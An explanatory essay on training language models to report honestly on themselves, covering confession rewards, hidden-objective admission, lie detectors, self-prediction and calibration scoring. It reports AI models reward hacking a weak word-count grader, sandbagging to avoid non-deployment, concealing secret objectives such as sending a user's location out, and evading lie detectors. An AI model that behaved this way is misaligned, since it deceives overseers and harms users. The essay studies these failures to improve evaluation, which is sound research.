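Ordinary training does little to reward language models for describing themselves accurately, so some developers have begun to reward accurate self-reports directly. This makes the reports harder to interpret. If a model admits to 40 per cent of its mistakes before such training and 80 per cent afterwards, it may have become more honest about mistakes it could already detect, become better at detecting them, or learned what the grader accepts, such as a long report that admits to a little of everything. An evaluator needs to distinguish these cases, because a model that has only learned to satisfy one grader may still hide its mistakes from everyone else.

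### A separate reward for the report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the best-known method. The model first answers the user, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on. The model then writes a confession in response to a system message. It lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, judges whether the answer followed each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for completeness and accuracy.

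That second score never affects the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a programming test and then admits it, the model keeps the reward for passing and earns another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a culprit can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep what he stole.

The grader of the confession usually doesn't know what happened. If OpenAI knew that an answer had broken a rule, it could penalise the answer directly. Developers can therefore use the method on almost any task, but they reward accounts that the grader finds accurate, and these may be wrong.

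### What the 4.4 per cent is a share of

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. Averaged across these evaluations, the probability of a "false negative", which OpenAI defines as the model breaking its instructions *and* not confessing, was 4.4 per cent. This figure is a share of all cases, including those where there was nothing to confess. It therefore differs from a normal false-negative rate, which would be the share of the model's misbehaviour that it did not confess.

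If a model misbehaves in a share m of cases and admits it in a share a of those, it misbehaves without admitting it in m(1 − a) of all cases. Three hypothetical models show that this combined rate is a poor measure of a.

| Misbehaves in | Admits | Silent misbehaviour, as % of all cases | Silent misbehaviour, as % of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% of cases | 74% of them | 4.4 | 26 |
| 5% of cases | 12% of them | 4.4 | 88 |
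| 50% of cases | 91% of them | 4.5 | 9 |

The first model fails to confess about a quarter of what it does wrong, and the second fails to confess nearly all of it. A developer could also lower the 4.4 per cent by making the model misbehave less, without changing how it confesses. To judge the confessions, an evaluator therefore needs the last column. The evaluator also needs the share of good answers after which the model confessed to something it hadn't done, because a model that always confessed would have no false negatives.

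An average can also hide differences between evaluations. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, using a judge that looked for the specific misbehaviour each evaluation was meant to provoke. On most evaluations, training made the model more likely to admit when it had misbehaved. Training changed little when the model had behaved well.

The exception was an evaluation of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. After training, it appeared to confess less often than before. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. They are important for a test of honesty because the motive separates sandbagging from an ordinary mistake.

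### A grader that the model could fool

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, such as a letter from a chef in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternate. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which the grader often accepted. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the wrong answers.

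The confessions, by contrast, became more accurate. By the end of training, the model admitted nearly every time that it had missed the required lengths, even though the grader of its confessions was just as easy to fool. This is encouraging because accurate reports didn't require a perfect grader.

It is less clear that the confession reward caused the improvement, because OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with the same training on answers but none on confessions. One of its researchers expected that accuracy would have stayed flat in that case. Samuel Marks, who works on honesty at Anthropic, thought it might have risen anyway, since a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it.

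The task needs skill as well as candour, because a model that can't count its words can't report them correctly. In a small independent reproduction with open models, most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the prompt told the models to number every word before reporting, so those errors evidently came from not checking. In the same reproduction, the trained model admitted only about 3 per cent of its failures when its instructions told it to claim full compliance whatever the truth.

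### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth in a confession will usually be easier for a model than fooling the grader, though they don't claim that the grader can't be fooled. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of passing the tests by cheating. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. But once the model has cheated, it can show exactly how, and the grader can easily check one specific admission. If the grader accepts a true confession with probability t and a false one with probability f, honesty has the higher expected reward whenever t is greater than f. Even a grader that accepts half of all false confessions will therefore encourage honesty if it accepts more than half of the true ones.

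Critics accept this for blatant cheating but doubt it for subtle cheating. One gave an example in which the grader has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing some complicated tampering, but a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the report as inaccurate. An honest report then passes with probability t = 0.95, and one that omits the tampering passes with probability f = 0.999, so the model does better by confessing only to a few trivial faults.

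Barak replied that OpenAI was experimenting with heavy penalties for omissions and with graders that get more computing time than the model. The two work best together. Suppose an accepted report scores 1 point and a rejected honest one scores 0. In the critic's example, the penalty for a detected omission would have to exceed 49 points for honesty to score higher on average. If a stronger grader detected the tampering 1 per cent of the time, a penalty of just over 4 points would be enough.

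Another objection, which doesn't depend on the odds of getting caught, is that a model could learn to report what a human would conclude from reading its work instead of what it knows. Both kinds of report earn the reward when the human would be right, but when the human would be wrong, only the report that matches the human's conclusion earns it. Barak answers that a model can't perfectly predict what a grader will believe, so admitting misbehaviour is the safer policy. That seems plausible for current models caught in obvious tricks, but less so as models get better at predicting their graders. I would not extend the results to cases where the grader couldn't have recognised the misbehaviour even with help. Adding a lie detector to training has a similar weakness. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector.

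### Admitting to hidden objectives

OpenAI's tests gave the model chances to misbehave but did not pressure it to lie afterwards. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) added that pressure by giving GPT-4.1 long tasks with a secret second objective and instructions to keep it confidential. Examples included booking only American Airlines flights, even when they cost far more, and sending the user's location to an outside email address indefinitely. When the researchers later asked GPT-4.1 whether it had a secret objective, it always said no.

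Their remedy used only school-level factual questions. In each training example, the assistant answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Each of the 385 questions appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, making 770 examples. After this training, the model nearly always admitted to having a hidden objective, and in the control runs, where it had none, it claimed one at most 1 per cent of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Under further questioning, the model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

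Two variations help to explain why the training worked. Li and colleagues had trained the model both to give wrong answers and to admit that they were wrong. When they trained it only on the admissions, it revealed no details of any objective, and detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks. GPT-4.1 already judged its answers to such questions correctly 99 per cent of the time, so there was little dishonesty to train away. Training it only on the wrong answers lowered this to 72 per cent, which left more dishonesty for training on the admissions to correct.

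The other variation used very hard questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer and presumably believed it. Training it to say, correctly, that this answer was false mostly removed the benefit, while training it to say that the answer was true restored much of it. The model thus became more willing to confess after learning to give reports that matched its beliefs but contradicted the facts. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that training can affect honesty and not only accuracy.

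The model may also have admitted the objective because the training made it less obedient in general, since admitting it meant disobeying an instruction to keep it secret. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the developer's 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

The objectives were also written in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat what it could read. A goal that a model picked up during training and that was never written down might be much harder to report. Privileged access played little part in detecting the objectives, since a trained copy that answered questions about the untrained model's transcripts detected them almost as well. After the training, the model still completed the objectives about as often as before, but then admitted to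 them.

### Models that may not have been lying

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared a wider range of techniques. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of their work, they used five settings in which models make statements that they are supposed to believe are false. Training on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest responses from 27 to 65 per cent. By Marks's account, training on self-reports like those in *Spilling the Beans* raised it to 52 per cent. When the researchers separately asked a model whether one of its statements was a lie, its answers distinguished lies from true statements fairly well (AUROCs of .82 to .88).

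Many of the models in such tests lie because researchers trained or instructed them to; *AI Safety at the Frontier* counts 32 in this case. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might have come to believe what it says, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveyed seven families of these models and found only limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. It concludes that existing models of this kind often don't hold the contrary belief that lying requires, which makes both good and bad results for lie detectors hard to interpret.

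This affects how to interpret the 27 and 65 per cent figures. If some of the models had sincerely adopted the false belief, training corrected that belief without making them more honest. MASK at least elicits the belief with neutral prompts before applying pressure. Studies of honesty training need the same step before and after training.

### More honest or more thorough

Marks, whose group did the Anthropic work, has assessed all three projects and concludes that training can correct dishonesty, and that the correction carries over to new situations, but only if the training includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. The experiments by Li and colleagues support this directly. Teaching a model to say that an elephant is larger than a mouse won't make it more honest if it already said so.

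He is less convinced that anyone has created a separate channel in which a model is honest even when its ordinary answers are dishonest. His group tried to build one by training models to be honest inside special tags. None of the versions did better than making the whole assistant more honest and then using the tags, and the models still lied inside the tags about the things they had learned to lie about elsewhere.

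OpenAI's confessions are meant to be such a channel, but Marks doubts that training improved them by making the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions among the failures they examined, either before or after it. If there was no deliberate concealment to begin with, the training can't have improved the results by removing it. Marks suggests that the model became more thorough.

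The OpenAI researchers accept much of this, but they don't think the model had merely adapted to its grader. The training prompt had the grader judge a report's accuracy in general terms, while the tests used a different prompt to judge whether the report revealed one specific kind of misbehaviour. This makes it unlikely that the model simply learned what the grader preferred, though it could still have learned a general habit of saying more. The training grader tended to prefer longer confessions, and on some evaluations the model also became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done. Gabriel Wu of OpenAI argued that trying harder to find the correct answer is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

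Wu is probably right if the goal is only to find faults in an answer, but measuring honesty depends on the difference, because a thorough model with something to hide could write a long, careful report that leaves it out. Marks proposed a test using a model that lies in its confessions before the training, so that there is dishonesty for the training to remove. He also suggested asking for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question, to find out whether the special format contributes anything.

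### Kinds of lie left out of training

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training models on false reasoning usually affected other tasks in almost the same way as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew led to little dishonesty elsewhere. These results give a reason to doubt that dishonesty in a language model is a single disposition, in which case training against some lies should reduce others.

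Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested the same question for self-reports. They collected lies that open models told under pressure in 12 settings, including flattery of a user's opinions, deliberately bad chess and false explanations of an answer. They then trained Gemma 3 models on half of the kinds of lie to say whether a response was a lie, and tested them on the other half. The AUROC rose from .60 to .95 on the kinds used in training but reached only .70 to .75 on the others, hardly better than asking a model without this training.

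Transfer seemed to depend on superficial resemblance. Training on one form of sandbagging, or pretended inability, helped with another, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly detect it. An evaluator who had tested only familiar kinds of lie would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of the training set a task the models could not do. In one setting, a star marked an answer, and the model chose it and then gave reasons that didn't mention the star. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the star's influence, the model isn't hiding anything, and training on "Did you lie?" won't help it detect that influence. Models were also better at judging whether "the assistant" in a transcript had lied than whether they themselves had. Some of the labels were doubtful too. When GPT-5 reviewed them with full information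 about each case, about a quarter changed.

The contrast with *Spilling the Beans* is smaller than it looks. In that paper, the model always had to report a written instruction, which it could read and describe. The Hopkins study covered many kinds of facts, some of which the model may have been unable to access. Scale also matters, since the much larger Qwen3-235B reached .98 to .99 with a simple prompt and no special training.

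### A model that describes its earlier self

Training on self-reports can also change the behaviour they describe. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions. In each training example, a model saw several questions of one type and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct response was that model's measured rate of yes answers.

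They tested the models on 40 categories of question kept out of training. The target was how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This gap varies widely between models, so general knowledge of AI systems is little help in predicting it. After training, they measured the gap again.

| Model | Prediction of its own gap, before training | Prediction of its new gap, after training | Match with the old gap, after training | Average change in the gap |
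|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | .27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | .05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | .12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | .04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, most of all in Llama. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model can partly describe the model it was before training, with Llama as their main example. The published correlations (the first three columns of figures here) appear to support that conclusion better for Qwen. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour (.95) more closely than its new behaviour (.85), while Llama's matched its new behaviour more closely. Either way, an evaluator who had compared the new predictions only with the old behaviour would have misjudged both models.

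A change in behaviour can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On a test of discrimination, the correlation between Gemma's self-report and its behaviour rose by .41 after training. A forecast based on other models' average behaviour, which doesn't use Gemma's self-report, improved too, by .12, because training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining .29 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. For Llama, the same correction removes .13 of a .22 gain.

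The gains were also narrow, as self-reports did not improve consistently on sycophancy or factual knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict simple properties of their next response, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but the average correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour rose only from .18 to .19.

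Other results are more hopeful. *Self-interpretability* reports that training models to describe how they weighed the features of some choices made their descriptions more accurate for choices outside the training. But the new choices resembled the old ones in form, so the training had to generalize less far than it would from answering yes-or-no questions to giving in to a user.

The reason for measuring everything again is simple arithmetic. Let R be the rate a model reports and B its actual rate, with 0 for before training and 1 for after. The change in its error is

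(R₁ − B₁) − (R₀ − B₀) = (R₁ − R₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

An evaluator who measures only the new report has to assume that training left the behaviour unchanged, so that B₁ − B₀ is zero. Suppose a model reports that it gives in to 10 per cent of users who insist on a mistake, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Training on its record raises the report to 30 per cent, which looks like a complete success. But if practice at describing itself as a model that gives in has raised the true rate to 50 per cent, the report is still 20 points too low.

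After every round of training, the evaluator should therefore measure the model's self-reports and behaviour again, both on new items of the kinds used in training and on kinds that were not. The evaluator should also compare the behaviour with a forecast made without consulting the model, in order to subtract any improvement that comes from the model becoming more predictable.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

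Confidence in factual answers is easier to train, because an answer key can show whether the model was right and no grader has to be persuaded. Standard training of this kind gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing and the stated confidence is irrelevant. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, subtracts a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

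y − (q − y)².

It isn't obvious that this is safe. A model might learn to give answers it knows are wrong and state zero confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated. But if the chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (p − q)².

The second term disappears when the model states its true chance, leaving p², which grows with that chance. An honest attempt with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model still does better by trying.

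This depends on the choice of scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule, has no upper limit and could make deliberately wrong answers worthwhile. With natural logarithms, the expected reward for an honest attempt would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for any chance between zero and about 65 per cent. On every question harder than that, the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and say so. It would be beautifully calibrated and useless.

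The Brier version also rewards resolution. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the rest. If it states the correct chance for each question, its average reward is 0.45 per question. If it always states its overall accuracy of 60 per cent, its average reward is 0.36. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

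The formula shows what the reward encourages on the training questions, but not how the model will behave on others. A model could earn a good reward by learning which kinds of training question it tends to get wrong, and the results of Yax and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may not carry over to a new subject. A test of transfer should report calibration and resolution separately, because a model that has only learned to lower all its confidences could improve its calibration without improving its resolution.
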